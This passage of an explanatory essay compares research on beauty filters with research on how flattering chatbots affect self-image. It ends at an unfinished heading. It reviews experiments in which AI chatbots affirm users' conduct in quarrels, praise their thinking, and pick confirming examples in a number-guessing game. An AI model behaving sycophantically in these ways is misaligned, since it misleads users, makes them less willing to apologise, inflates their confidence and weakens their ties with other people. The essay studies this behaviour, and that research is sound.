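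This figure covers all social media use, including by people who only read about football. Filters could easily have a larger effect. The same meta-analysis found that in experiments, idealised images on social media made people's body image worse by about 0.6 standard deviations compared with images unrelated to appearance, although the effect shrank when the researchers removed outliers. Either such effects mostly wear off, or total use is a poor measure of how many idealised images a person sees.

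*Navigating Beauty Standards on Social Media* looked more narrowly at appearance-related activity, and it did separate differences between people from changes within them. It followed 2,500 adolescents aged 11 to 16 over three rounds. The more active adolescents were more dissatisfied with their bodies, as in other studies. But when an adolescent became more active than usual, their dissatisfaction did not go up by the next round. We would expect this if dissatisfied adolescents are drawn to such activity and the activity itself has little effect. The result does not settle the question for filters, because they are only one of the things people do with their appearance online.

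The thesis *Reel life*, from Macquarie University in Australia, examined retouching specifically. Adolescents who retouched their selfies were more likely to meet the criteria for an eating disorder at the time. But over two years, neither retouching nor worries about weight and shape directly predicted the other. The worries did predict retouching indirectly, as adolescents who worried about their weight and shape objectified themselves more a year later and retouched more the year after that. Retouching also indirectly predicted having an eating disorder two years later, through worries about weight and shape.

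These results may not contradict those of Wang and colleagues as much as they seem to. The thesis covered weight and shape, whereas dissatisfaction with the face led the Chinese adolescents to edit. An effect visible after six months could also have faded after two years, which is a long time in adolescence.

### Editing without posting

Editing a photo can also make people feel better, at least for a while. Wick and Keel (2020), in *Posting edited photos of the self*, surveyed 2,485 American undergraduates. The 27 percent who posted edited photos of themselves reported more disordered eating and anxiety than the rest, but not more depression. Eighty of these students then took part in an experiment. When they edited photos without posting them, their worries about weight and shape decreased immediately, and they felt less sad some time later. When they posted edited photos, these worries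 increased, and posting reinforced their anxiety and their urges to exercise and eat less.

This pattern could keep people editing, because editing brings relief, which rewards the habit, and posting brings the worry back. The experiment cannot show how the habit starts, because all 80 students already had it.

Wick and Keel's results suggest that the harm comes from showing the photo to an audience, while Wang and colleagues found that editing predicted later dissatisfaction and posting did not. Both could be right if the distress after posting passes quickly and people who edit often slowly learn to look for flaws, but neither study tested this. If the audience causes the harm, filter research tells us less about the effects of praise from a chatbot, which people usually read alone.

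### Cosmetic surgery and body dysmorphic disorder

The most alarming claim about filters is that they drive people to cosmetic surgery or cause body dysmorphic disorder, a mental illness in which people are preoccupied with flaws that others barely notice or cannot see. The popular term "Snapchat dysmorphia" suggests this link. Bugeja and colleagues say it refers to people, mostly women under 35, who are preoccupied with perceived flaws and use editing tools to deal with them. It is not a medical diagnosis, and under this definition either the preoccupation or the editing could have come first.

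A surgeon's report that a patient brought in a filtered selfie and asked to look like it is good evidence of what that patient wanted, but poor evidence that filters increase the demand for surgery, because surgeons mainly see people who are already considering it. A patient who would once have brought a magazine photo of an actress may now bring a filtered selfie because she has it on her phone. To find out whether filters create new patients, researchers would need to follow people who use filters and people who don't, including those who never visit a clinic.

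Trends in cosmetic procedures also don't show whether filters make people less satisfied over time. Bugeja and colleagues note that popular cosmetic procedures in Australia have increased substantially since 2000, as has social media use. But Snapchat did not introduce live face filters until 2015, so something else must have started the rise.

Surveys show that women who edit their photos view cosmetic surgery more favourably than women who don't. Bugeja and colleagues measured this attitude on a scale from 15 to 105, using statements such as "I have sometimes thought about having cosmetic surgery". At the same level of self-esteem, women who never edited their selfies scored 55 on average, those who sometimes did scored 63, and those who often did scored 73. The difference between the highest and lowest groups is about 0.9 standard deviations, far larger than the links between editing and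 dissatisfaction in most surveys.

Among women with the same level of self-esteem, however, the frequent editors were no less satisfied with their looks. This doesn't fit well with the idea that editing leads women to surgery by making them dislike their faces. Perhaps some women see nothing wrong with improving their appearance, whether with an app or an injection. Bugeja and colleagues also point out that accepting cosmetic surgery doesn't mean a woman will have it.

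The best evidence that editing comes first is a 2022 study by Wang and colleagues, which Bugeja and colleagues summarise. Adolescents who edited their selfies were later more likely to consider cosmetic surgery, and dissatisfaction with their faces helped to explain why. This order of events makes the result more worrying than a survey of attitudes. But the adolescents were only considering surgery, and lasting insecurity could again explain both the editing and the interest in surgery.

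The evidence that filters cause body dysmorphic disorder is even weaker. Bugeja and colleagues cite research in which people with dysmorphic tendencies were more likely to edit their photos, but we would expect this even if editing were harmless. The dysmorphic thoughts in the slimming-filter experiment also don't show that filters cause the disorder, because someone can have such thoughts for an afternoon without the persistent preoccupation that causes serious distress or disrupts daily life.

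## How does praise from a chatbot differ from a beautified photo?

Even if beauty filters slowly make some people less happy with their looks, praise from a chatbot may not have the same effect. A filter shows people an improved version of themselves, whereas a chatbot tells them that they are already good or that what they did was right. Its praise is therefore more like a compliment from a parent, teacher or spouse, which psychologists have studied for decades. Some of their results resemble the harm people fear from filters, but others suggest quite different harms, or benefits.

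### How soon reality intrudes

Praise from a chatbot can go unchallenged for much longer than a beautified photo. A woman who closes a filter will see her real face in a mirror within hours, and she can't easily deny what she sees. Suppose instead that a man asks a chatbot whether he was wrong to shout at his brother, and it replies that his anger was understandable because his brother had been dismissive. The brother isn't there to give his side and may never learn about the conversation. If the brother complains about the shouting a week later, the man can treat the complaint as more proof that his brother is dismissive.

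How soon people find out that a chatbot's praise was wrong depends on what it praised. A programmer whose code doesn't work finds out in seconds, and a student finds out when the teacher returns the essay. A novelist may wait a year for a publisher's rejection and can then blame the publisher's taste. Someone told they are a good parent may never get a clear answer from anyone else about whether that is true.

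### What the praise is about

Filters alter people's appearance, while chatbots comment on their work, ideas, decisions and character. Some of these, like looks, can always be better, so praise for someone's writing could leave them wanting to improve it further. But if a chatbot tells a woman that she was right to end a friendship, she can't aim to be even more right. In Higgins's terms, that verdict closes a gap between her actual self and her sense of duty, which should relieve her guilt whether or not it was warranted.

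Praise can also make people think about a standard they had been ignoring. In a 2018 experiment, Tiggemann and Barbato showed women Instagram photos of other women. Those who saw compliments on the other women's looks beneath the photos were less satisfied with their own bodies afterward than those who saw comments about the places in the photos. The compliments were for someone else, so the experiment doesn't show how praise affects the person who receives it. But the result fits the make-up experiments, where people reacted worse when the task drew attention to appearance. A chatbot that rates every poem might have a similar effect on someone who used to write poems without wondering how good they were.

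### Conversation, understanding and advice

A filter makes the same changes whatever the user thinks of them. A chatbot responds to the user's own account of events, which usually leaves things out, and it can give reasons for its praise. A user who doubts a compliment can ask "Really?" and get several arguments for it, which they can later repeat to a partner or a boss. The chatbot may also agree with a harsh self-description, such as a user's claim that they ruin every relationship. Agreeing without any grounds is sycophantic by Li, Barry and colleagues' test, even when the reply is unflattering.

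A good conversation with a chatbot can also make people feel understood, which a filter doesn't do. This might make the praise more convincing, since a compliment means more from someone who seems to know the whole story. But feeling understood may also be good for people in itself.

Finally, people act on what chatbots tell them. A chatbot that agrees a user's manager is unreasonable may then help write the resignation letter. If the user was wrong about the manager and sends the letter, the harm is a lost job. The user may think as highly of themselves as before, so a study that measured only self-image would miss this harm.

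### Three rival predictions

These differences suggest three things that might happen to someone who gets a lot of praise from a chatbot.

1. They set a higher standard for themselves and become less satisfied, as some filter users may.
2. They come to believe the praise. They become more satisfied with themselves but make more mistakes about their own abilities and conduct.
3. They set a higher standard for other people, who seem cold or critical next to the chatbot.

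An example with invented numbers shows how these would look in a study. Nadia writes short stories. She rates her writing 6 out of 10 and would like it to be an 8, so the gap between her actual and ideal self is 2. Her writing group would also give her a 6, so her view of herself is accurate. She then shows her stories to a chatbot for some months, and it calls all of them extraordinary.

| What happens to Nadia | Actual self | Ideal self | Gap |
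|---|---|---|---|
| before the chatbot | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| she only raises her standard | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| she only believes the praise | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| she believed it, then accepts the group's 6 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| she believes the praise and raises her standard | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| she did both, then accepts the group's 6 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

If Nadia only raises her standard, the gap widens immediately. If she only believes the praise, the gap disappears until she reads a story to her group and accepts their opinion. It is then no wider than it was at the start, although losing two points in one evening probably hurts more than never having had them.

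If she both believes the praise and raises her standard, the result depends on when a researcher questions her. Straight after a chat, the gap would have narrowed from 2 to 1, but after the group's meeting it would be 3, larger than before she started. Researchers in the filter experiments also questioned participants too early.

Nadia could also reject the group's opinion. She would then still think she is an 8, the gap would stay closed, and she would keep overrating her work by two points.

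The third prediction needs a different measurement. Suppose Nadia used to consider a reader supportive if they gave her at least a 6, and the chatbot has got her used to 9. Her view of her own writing hasn't changed, so the gap is still 2. But her group, which likes her stories as much as before, now falls three points short of what she expects from a friend. A questionnaire only about Nadia herself would show no effect.

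### Does praise raise people's standards?

*The delicate art of raising children's self-esteem*, an article in BOLD by the psychologist Eddie Brummelman, retells the story of Linda, a 12-year-old who reached the third level of a video game. Her father told her she was an expert with perfect coordination. Linda thought she had been lucky and might not even reach the second level next time, so she stopped playing.

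In *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014) tested whether praise has this effect. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 240 children aged 8 to 12 copied a Van Gogh painting of wild roses for a professional painter to look at. The painter didn't exist, but each child got a handwritten note from him. The researchers randomly chose whether the note called the drawing "incredibly beautiful", called it "beautiful", or gave no praise. The children then chose four times between drawing a difficult figure and an easy one. The researchers had told them that they would make more mistakes on the difficult figures but also learn more.

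On average, the praise made no difference. But children with low self-esteem chose fewer difficult figures after hearing "incredibly beautiful" than after hearing "beautiful", while children with high self-esteem chose more. The discouraging effect was statistically reliable only for children at least 1.3 standard deviations below the average in self-esteem, and the encouraging effect only for those at least half a standard deviation above it. If self-esteem follows a bell curve, about one child in ten is in the first group and three in ten are in the second. Inflated praise therefore backfires, as the usual summary has it, for a small group of children, though they may be the ones who need encouragement most.

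Brummelman and colleagues think the word "incredibly" sets a standard that insecure children are afraid of missing. They ruled out two other explanations because these children found the stronger praise just as sincere and didn't take it as a sign that the painter thought they had little ability. But the researchers never asked the children what standard they felt they had to meet, so their explanation rests on ruling out the other two.

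The next experiment supports only part of this account. In *Parental praise and children's exploration*, Brummelman, Grapsas and van der Kooij (2022) had 202 children copy a line in virtual reality without being able to see what they drew. Halfway through, a parent said "You did well", said "You did incredibly well", or gave no praise. To see whether the children were trying something new, the researchers measured how much they varied their movements after a miss. "You did well" made children with low self-esteem vary their movements more and children with high self-esteem vary them less. Compared with no praise, "You did incredibly well" had no detectable effect on children, whatever their self-esteem.

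Trying a new movement is different from choosing a harder task, so this isn't a direct replication. Still, plain praise seems to help insecure children in both experiments, while the evidence that inflated praise harms them is less consistent. If the same holds for chatbots, the amount of exaggeration matters, and a modest "this works well" could do more good than "this is extraordinary".

Praise may also work differently when it is about the person rather than their effort. In *On feeding those hungry for praise*, Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014) found that praise such as "You're great!" made children more ashamed when they later failed, especially if they had low self-esteem. One explanation is that children who take success as proof that they are great also take failure as proof that they aren't. In *Effects of Praise and "Easy" Feedback*, Bennett-Pierre and colleagues (2024)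 praised children for solving a puzzle and then gave them a harder one that they could not finish. But in tests registered in advance, they found no difference between "You must be good at puzzles" and "You must have worked hard on that puzzle". With 150 children spread over five kinds of feedback, though, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

If inflated praise does hurt insecure people, the harm could lead to more praise and then more harm. Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues asked 712 adults, mostly parents, what they would say to imaginary children who had just done something well. The adults inflated 33 percent of their praise for children with low self-esteem, compared with 18 percent for the others. Brummelman, Crocker and Bushman (2016) suggest in *The Praise Paradox* that this may create a loop, in which praise lowers a child's self-worth after a setback and adults respond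 with more praise. A chatbot that tries to cheer up someone who sounds insecure could start the same loop and continue it indefinitely.

Praise from a chatbot may create less pressure than praise from a person. A child may worry that a painter or a parent will be disappointed next time. Nadia has little reason to worry, because the chatbot called her last ten stories extraordinary and will probably say the same about the next one. If praise raises standards mainly because people fear letting someone down, the first prediction should hold less often for chatbots than for parents. It could still hold for people who take the praise as a measure of what they can do.

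### Do people believe praise?

The second prediction requires people to believe what the chatbot tells them. The psychologist William Swann's self-verification theory gives a reason to doubt that everyone will. According to the theory, people want others to see them as they see themselves, even if they think poorly of themselves, because it makes other people's behaviour easier to predict. In *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, Kwang and Swann (2010) reviewed experiments that tested whether this wish is stronger than the wish for praise. Seih and colleagues (2013) report that people favoured praise in their emotional responses, but favoured evaluations that matched their view of themselves when they made more considered judgements. Even people with a low opinion of themselves felt better after praise.

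People with negative self-views may enjoy a chatbot's compliments without quite believing them or thinking any better of themselves the next day. The enjoyment could still bring them back for more. They may also be more drawn to praise when they don't stop to think. When Swann and colleagues had such people choose between a favourable and an unfavourable evaluator, those who had to choose quickly picked the favourable one, and only those with time to think picked the unfavourable one. Someone who opens a chatbot late at night, tired and upset, probably isn't thinking hard about whose opinion is more accurate.

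The best-known evidence that praise can hurt people who don't believe it comes from *Positive self-statements* (Wood, Perunovic and Lee, 2009). The paper reported that people with low self-esteem felt worse after repeating "I'm a lovable person" than similar people who didn't. Perhaps repeating it reminded them of reasons it might be false. Wood suggested to National Geographic that people may do better with specific claims that are hard to dispute, such as "I choose good gifts for people" instead of "I'm a generous person".

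The 2009 finding is well known, but a later paper failed to replicate it. *On the failure to replicate past findings regarding positive affirmations and self-esteem* (Flynn and Bordieri, 2020) reports two studies with about 225 and 237 people. In the first, people who used a positive affirmation felt no better or worse than people who did not, whatever their self-esteem. The second compared affirmations with writing about personal values and also found no difference, but this is weaker evidence because both exercises could have had the same effect. The 2009 result is therefore a weak basis for predicting harm from chatbots.

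Hearing from someone else that you are lovable is different from telling yourself so. In *Self-Esteem Maintenance Processes*, Josephs, Bosson and Jacobs (2003) gave 144 students with high or low self-esteem a series of anagrams. For some students, the anagrams got easier so that they would feel they were improving. Later, an experimenter glanced at a screen and told each student either that they had done really well on a couple of anagrams near the end or that the result was about what the experimenter had expected. Students with low self-esteem gave themselves little credit for the improvement they had felt. But when the experimenter praised them, they believed they had improved, as students with high self-esteem did.

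A chatbot is an outsider, like the experimenter, but most of its information about a person comes from that person. Someone who tells a chatbot about a quarrel but leaves out the worst thing they said may remember it when the chatbot compliments their patience, and dismiss the compliment. Praise for an essay or a program is harder to dismiss because the chatbot has the work itself. If the source is what matters, people with low self-esteem should believe a chatbot's praise of their work more readily than its praise of their character. Researchers could test this by giving the same people both kinds of praise.

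People also discount praise when they know what praise others got. In *You did incredibly well!*, Schoneveld and Brummelman (2023) asked 63 schoolchildren about two pupils with the same test score. When the teacher told one pupil they had done well and the other they had done incredibly well, 79 percent of the children thought the second pupil was less smart, assuming that this pupil had needed to work harder. But children don't seem to apply this reasoning to themselves. *Does teacher praise make children feel less smart?* (2026) found no sign of that effect in two preregistered virtual classroom experiments with 212 and 225 children, and the second experiment suggested that children took the praise to mean that the teacher liked them. Chatbot users rarely see what the chatbot tells other people, so they lack even the comparison that might make them suspicious.

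### Inflated self-views and other people

Some people do take on an inflated view of themselves. In *Origins of narcissism in children*, Brummelman and colleagues (2015) surveyed 565 Dutch children and their parents four times, six months apart. Narcissism here means feeling superior to others and entitled to privileges, not a personality disorder. Children whose parents overvalued them were more narcissistic later, but their self-esteem did not rise. Parental warmth, however, predicted higher self-esteem. Brummelman says in Ohio State University's *How parents may help create their own little narcissists* that parents may overvalue their children hoping to raise their self-esteem, but make them more narcissistic instead.

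This study has a similar limitation to the filter surveys. Lasting differences between families, perhaps inherited, might explain both the parents' opinions and the children's narcissism. The study also measured what parents thought of their children, not what they said to them.

A smaller study by the same group in 2017 did record parents' praise, in 120 Dutch families. Inflated praise predicted lower self-esteem later. It also predicted more narcissism, but only in children who already had high self-esteem. If chatbots have similar effects, the first two predictions could each be right for different people. Insecure users would feel that they can't live up to the praise, and confident users would agree with it, so an average over both groups might show no effect.

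Researchers disagree about whether an inflated self-view is bad for the person who has it. In *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues combined the results of many studies and concluded that people who see themselves too favourably tend to be better adjusted personally, but the results for their relationships were mixed. However, EHS Today describes four studies, with 295 American undergraduates and 2,780 Hong Kong school students, in which people who greatly overrated their performance were more likely to feel dejected. In two of these studies, the researchers used false feedback to make weak performers think they had done well.

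These findings may be compatible because a generally rosy view of oneself is hard to disprove, while a mistaken view of one's test performance is easy to disprove. Nadia can go on thinking she is gifted for years, even if she has to accept that she lost a competition. Happiness may also cause the rosy view rather than result from it. Either way, the disappointment in the second prediction would occur mainly where outside feedback is clear and prompt, as with exams and job applications, and rarely where it is vague, as in quarrels.

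Research on human praise offers less evidence on the third prediction, but it suggests how the prediction might come true. In *Embracing the Bitter "Truth"*, Swann and colleagues (1992) found that people were more committed to spouses who saw them as they saw themselves, even when that view was negative. If a wife sees her husband as he sees himself, and a chatbot then raises his opinion of himself while hers stays the same, she will seem to underrate him. If commitment depends on the two views matching, his should fall, even though she has done nothing differently.

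This inference comes from couples studied at one point in time, and the match might result from commitment rather than cause it. The narcissism study gives the inference some support, since people who feel entitled to special treatment are more likely to find ordinary treatment insulting. But neither study looked at people who got used to an unusually generous partner and then returned to ordinary ones, which is the closest human equivalent of the third prediction.

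### When praise and support help

There is good evidence that feeling supported can benefit people, whereas all three predictions assume that praise harms them. In 2018, Reis and colleagues reported experiments on perceived responsiveness, the sense that a partner understands, values and cares about you. People who felt this were more intellectually humble, meaning more willing to recognise the limits of what they knew. A plausible reason is that people who feel secure have less need to defend themselves. If a chatbot can give people the same feeling, validation might make them less sure that they were right in a quarrel, contrary to the second prediction.

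Much depends on whether the chatbot only soothes people or also endorses their side of the story. Chi and colleagues found that these are largely separate behaviors. The research on parents supports a similar distinction, because parents' warmth predicted children's self-esteem but their overvaluation did not. In BOLD, Brummelman advises showing children that they are accepted even when they fail, and being realistic about how well they did.

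Short self-affirmation exercises, which remind people of their inner strengths, can also help. Carrier Management (2025) reports on a review of 129 studies, with 17,748 participants, in which the exercises improved wellbeing on average. They differ from praise because people think about what matters to them and nobody judges how well they are doing. But a chatbot could easily lead someone through such an exercise.

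Praise can also be true. Many people underrate themselves, and for them a favourable answer may be more accurate than their own opinion. Suppose Nadia had first rated her writing a 4, when her group would have given it a 6. A chatbot that persuaded her it was a 6 would have corrected her mistake and cut the gap to her ideal from 4 to 2. When she read her next story to the group, they would have confirmed the praise.

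## What have experiments with validating chatbots found?

Since 2025, researchers have run experiments in which some people talk to a chatbot that takes their side and others talk to one that doesn't. A single conversation with the affirming chatbot can make people more certain that they are right and raise their opinion of their own qualities. At the end of the longest experiment, which lasted three weeks, people with an affirming chatbot rated themselves about as highly as people with a neutral one, but were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people. Of the three predictions about praise, the evidence so far best fits the prediction that people come to expect more of others.

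### How often chatbots take the user's side

In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues first checked whether ordinary chatbots affirm people more than other people do. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. About 3,000 of the test prompts were ordinary requests for advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had also answered. Another 2,000 came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all of these cases. The remaining 6,500 or so were statements about something potentially harmful, such as forging a signature.

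One Reddit poster found no bins in a park and hung some rubbish on a tree. The top reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up commendable and the lack of bins unfortunate.

The study's best-known figure, that AI models affirm users 49 percent more often than people do, is really a difference in percentage points. In the October 2025 preprint, among replies that took a side on a request for advice, people affirmed the user 39 percent of the time and the models 77 to 94 percent. The models' average was about 87 percent, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), the 49 percent combines these requests with the Reddit conflicts. In those conflicts, the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases and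 Reddit readers did so in none, so a relative increase cannot be calculated.

The percentages for advice leave out replies that took no clear side, which were the majority. If we count all replies, GPT-5 explicitly affirmed the user 39 percent of the time and people did so 12 percent of the time, while two of the smallest models were no more affirming than people. The 51 percent is also hard to interpret, because readers had blamed the poster in every case and a model choosing at random would have sided with the poster half the time. The differences between models are more informative. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that Qwen sided with the poster in 79 percent of the cases, which is clear leniency, and Gemini in only 18 percent.

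Another objection is that people flatter each other too. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes a letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University argues that popular online comments may not capture how people respond to each other in real life. Cheng and colleagues replied that they had deliberately compared AI with people who had no stake in the conflict, and that the results held up when they used paid online raters instead. They left open whether friends would be more or less like the chatbots. Friends who hear about a quarrel may be just as quick to say "you did nothing wrong", in which case chatbots add to flattery that people already get.

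### One conversation about a quarrel

The three experiments that followed had 2,405 participants in total. In one, 804 people read about a conflict from Reddit, imagined they were the poster, and then read an AI reply that either defended or blamed them. In one conflict, a man at his brother's house for Christmas told his parents that his wife was six weeks pregnant. The brother's wife had miscarried three weeks before. The affirming reply called it natural to share such joyful news, and the critical one called the timing inconsiderate.

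People who read an affirming reply rated their behaviour about two points more right on a seven-point scale and were about one and a half points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The conflicts were usually minor, such as not inviting a sibling to a party. Affirmation had smaller effects in this experiment, making people feel one point more right and half a point less willing to make amends. Perhaps people are harder to sway about their own quarrels because they know more about them than any chatbot does.

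The Decoder reports that participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. After a critical reply from the chatbot, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent after an affirming one.

The affirming chatbot mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to discuss how that person might see things. Neither chatbot was allowed to suggest any action in the live conversations unless the user asked about it. The affirming chatbot could therefore rarely advise people against apologising, so their reluctance to apologise probably came from hearing that they were in the right.

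These experiments had no neutral chatbot. In the live experiment, researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference between the groups could mean that the affirming chatbot made people surer of themselves, that the critical one made them doubt themselves, or both. Niu, by contrast, compared the beauty filter with a neutral condition, an ordinary camera.

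In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), a team that included Cheng, later compared an affirming chatbot with a neutral one. Among 1,099 people, one affirming conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. Blame and perspective-taking aren't the same as feeling right or wanting to apologise, but the result suggests that some of the earlier effect came from the critical chatbot.

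Still, the earlier comparison is useful because the affirming chatbot was close to what people normally get. GPT-4o and GPT-5 affirmed users at similar rates when Cheng and colleagues gave them the same conversations without special instructions. The experiments therefore show roughly what would change if people asked a stern critic about a quarrel instead of an ordinary chatbot.

### Political views and feeling better than average

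Feeling right about one quarrel is a narrow change in how people see themselves. The best evidence of a broader change comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four language models and four political topics. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, the topics included gun rights and abortion, and participants stated their views and how certain they were before the researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot.

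Brief conversations with an affirming chatbot made people's views more extreme and made them more certain of those views, while conversations with a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. The affirming chatbot also made people more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. This self-enhancement is what we would expect if people believe the praise.

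Surprisingly, a chat about politics changed how people rated their own empathy. Someone praised for her arguments might reasonably conclude that she is clever, but her arguments are little evidence of how well she understands other people's feelings. Perhaps praise puts people in a good mood, and people in a good mood rate themselves higher on everything. If so, the effect should fade with the mood.

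The instructions may also have made the effect larger than it would be with an ordinary chatbot. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, later based one of their chatbots on the same approach and describe it as validating people enthusiastically and making them feel intelligent and correct. People who then rate themselves as more intelligent may partly be repeating what the chatbot just told them.

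Rathje and colleagues also separated the effects of a chatbot presenting facts that support the user's opinion from the effects of it telling the user that the opinion is a good one. The one-sided facts made people's views more extreme, while the validation made them enjoy the conversation. A chatbot that stopped complimenting users could therefore still make their views more extreme if it kept giving them only facts that support their side.

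### A guessing game with numbers

A game shows how one-sided information can mislead even people who aren't looking for flattery. Batista and Griffiths showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to guess the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people would guess something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two". In each of three rounds, players told a chatbot their guess, said how confident they were, and saw another sequence that fitted the true rule.

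Suppose a player thinks two rules are equally likely, "even numbers going up by two" and "any three even numbers". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that no number is higher than 20. Only eight sequences fit the narrow rule, from 2-4-6 to 16-18-20, while 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 fit the broad one. The player guesses the narrow rule, and the chatbot shows 8-10-12. If it had drawn this sequence at random, the probability would be 1/8 under the narrow rule and 1/1,000 under the broad one. The odds in favour of the narrow rule would then be

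(1/8) ÷ (1/1,000) = 125 to 1

and the player should be more than 99 percent sure of it. But the chatbot chose 8-10-12 to fit the player's guess, and it would have done that whichever rule was true. The new sequence is therefore no evidence either way, and the player should still think the two rules equally likely.

Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. When a chatbot chooses examples to fit people's guesses and they think the examples are random, they become more and more confident in their guesses, but as a group they get no closer to the truth. On average, each guess stays as popular as it was before the chatbot showed them anything. The proof assumes only that people don't realise how the chatbot picks its examples, so they don't have to be vain or biased for this to happen.

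The experiment mostly bore this out.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Players who found the rule | Change in confidence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| as ordinary GPT-5.1 does, without instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| to fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| to contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| at random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The differences in confidence are large and clear. The differences in how often players found the rule are less clear, because the gap between 8.4 and 14.1 percent could easily be chance. Random sequences did help, making players about five times as likely to find the rule as players with the ordinary chatbot. Most of them still failed, but they knew they didn't have the answer. Players in this group were also more likely to quit before giving a final confidence rating, though that is unlikely to explain a 60-point difference in confidence.

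A fifth chatbot was instructed to praise the player's thinking but not told which sequences to choose. About 11.8 percent of its players found the rule, roughly twice the share with the ordinary chatbot. This difference may also be due to chance, but there is no sign that the praise did any harm. That is consistent with the political experiments, in which one-sided facts hardened people's views and validation only made the chat more pleasant.

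Filters have no equivalent of this process, because a filtered face doesn't come with a stream of evidence that the person really looks like that. If chatbots make people overconfident mainly by selecting what evidence they see, filter research could not have predicted it.

### Three weeks of affirmation

The experiments described so far measured people right after one short session. Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for longer and ran four other studies to help interpret the results. Altogether, 3,075 Americans took part between January and April 2026. The chatbots used GPT-4o and had the same instructions on tone and style. The affirming one supported the user's views, while the neutral one offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Language models tend to affirm people even when not instructed to, so the researchers used a second step to remove any validation from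 the neutral chatbot's replies.

The researchers first asked 228 people what kind of support they would want with a personal problem, either from an AI or from someone close to them. People cared much more about receiving understanding (d = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) from a person than from an AI, but wanted practical advice and new perspectives equally from both. Another 391 people then discussed a real problem with one of the chatbots. They rated the affirming chatbot higher than the neutral one on understanding (d = 0.54) and recognition (d = 0.73), but not on information. The affirming chatbot therefore mainly provided the kinds of support that the first group had preferred to get from people close to them.

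In a third study, 592 people named someone they would normally go to with their problem, talked to a chatbot about it, and then imagined talking to that person. Those who had used the affirming chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were somewhat larger among participants who named a friend or relative than in the full sample, which also included those who named a romantic partner.

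For the three-week trial, the researchers recruited a sample that matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned people to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, and analysed data from 1,364 of them. The challenging chatbot questioned users' views and pointed out flaws in their reasoning. Each person with a chatbot had 12 conversations of at least seven turns about personal matters. These involved something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so that automatic approval could do some harm.

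The table shows how people who used the affirming chatbot differed from people who used the neutral one. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence that a difference isn't due to chance.

| What the researchers measured | Difference with the affirming chatbot | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| satisfaction with real social interactions | lower | 0.20 | 0.022 |
| preference for asking friends and family for advice over the AI | weaker | 0.19 | 0.034 |
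| feeling better understood by people than by the AI | weaker | 0.25 | below 0.001 |
| rating oneself above the average person | none detected | 0.06 | 0.263 |
| rating oneself above people one knows | perhaps slightly higher | 0.11 | 0.080 |
| feeling understood by other people | none detected | −0.08 | 0.295 |
| intellectual humility | none detected | 0.01 | 0.861 |
| time spent with other people | none detected | −0.03 | 0.719 |

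People felt more understood by the affirming chatbot from the start, and the feeling grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot remembered nothing from earlier conversations. They also felt better after each session, but their emotional wellbeing was no better than that of people who used the neutral or challenging chatbot.

People felt very well understood by the affirming chatbot, but they were neither more nor less intellectually humble than people who used the neutral one. This goes against the hope that chatbots might make people humbler by making them feel understood, as partners did in Reis and colleagues' experiments.

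### Does the higher opinion of oneself last?

The trial and the political experiments seem to conflict on whether affirmation makes people think more highly of themselves. The simplest explanation is timing. Rathje and colleagues asked people after a brief conversation, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues compared people's self-ratings before and after three weeks of ordinary life. A boost that lasted an hour after each chat would show up in the first design but not the second. During those weeks, people also heard from partners, colleagues and friends, who may have been less flattering.

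The conversations also differed. A chatbot that tries to make people feel intelligent should raise their opinion of their intelligence more than one that supports their decision to skip a family dinner. The trial also compared affirming responses with neutral ones, which should produce a smaller difference than comparing affirming responses with disagreement.

The trial could also have missed a small effect. With a d of 0.06 and a p-value of 0.263, the true effect probably lies between −0.05 and 0.17, which rules out a large rise in self-enhancement after three weeks of this sort of affirmation. People may also have begun to rate themselves above particular people they know, since the difference on that comparison was larger and closer to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

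So people do seem to believe a chatbot's praise for a while, as the second prediction says, but there is no good evidence yet that the belief builds up over time. There is also no sign in the trial that people think less of themselves than before when they return from a flattering chatbot to ordinary company. This matters for the comparison with filters because the filter experiments ended before people went back to the mirror, while the chatbot trial ran long enough for people to return to ordinary company many times.

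### Why were people less satisfied with others?

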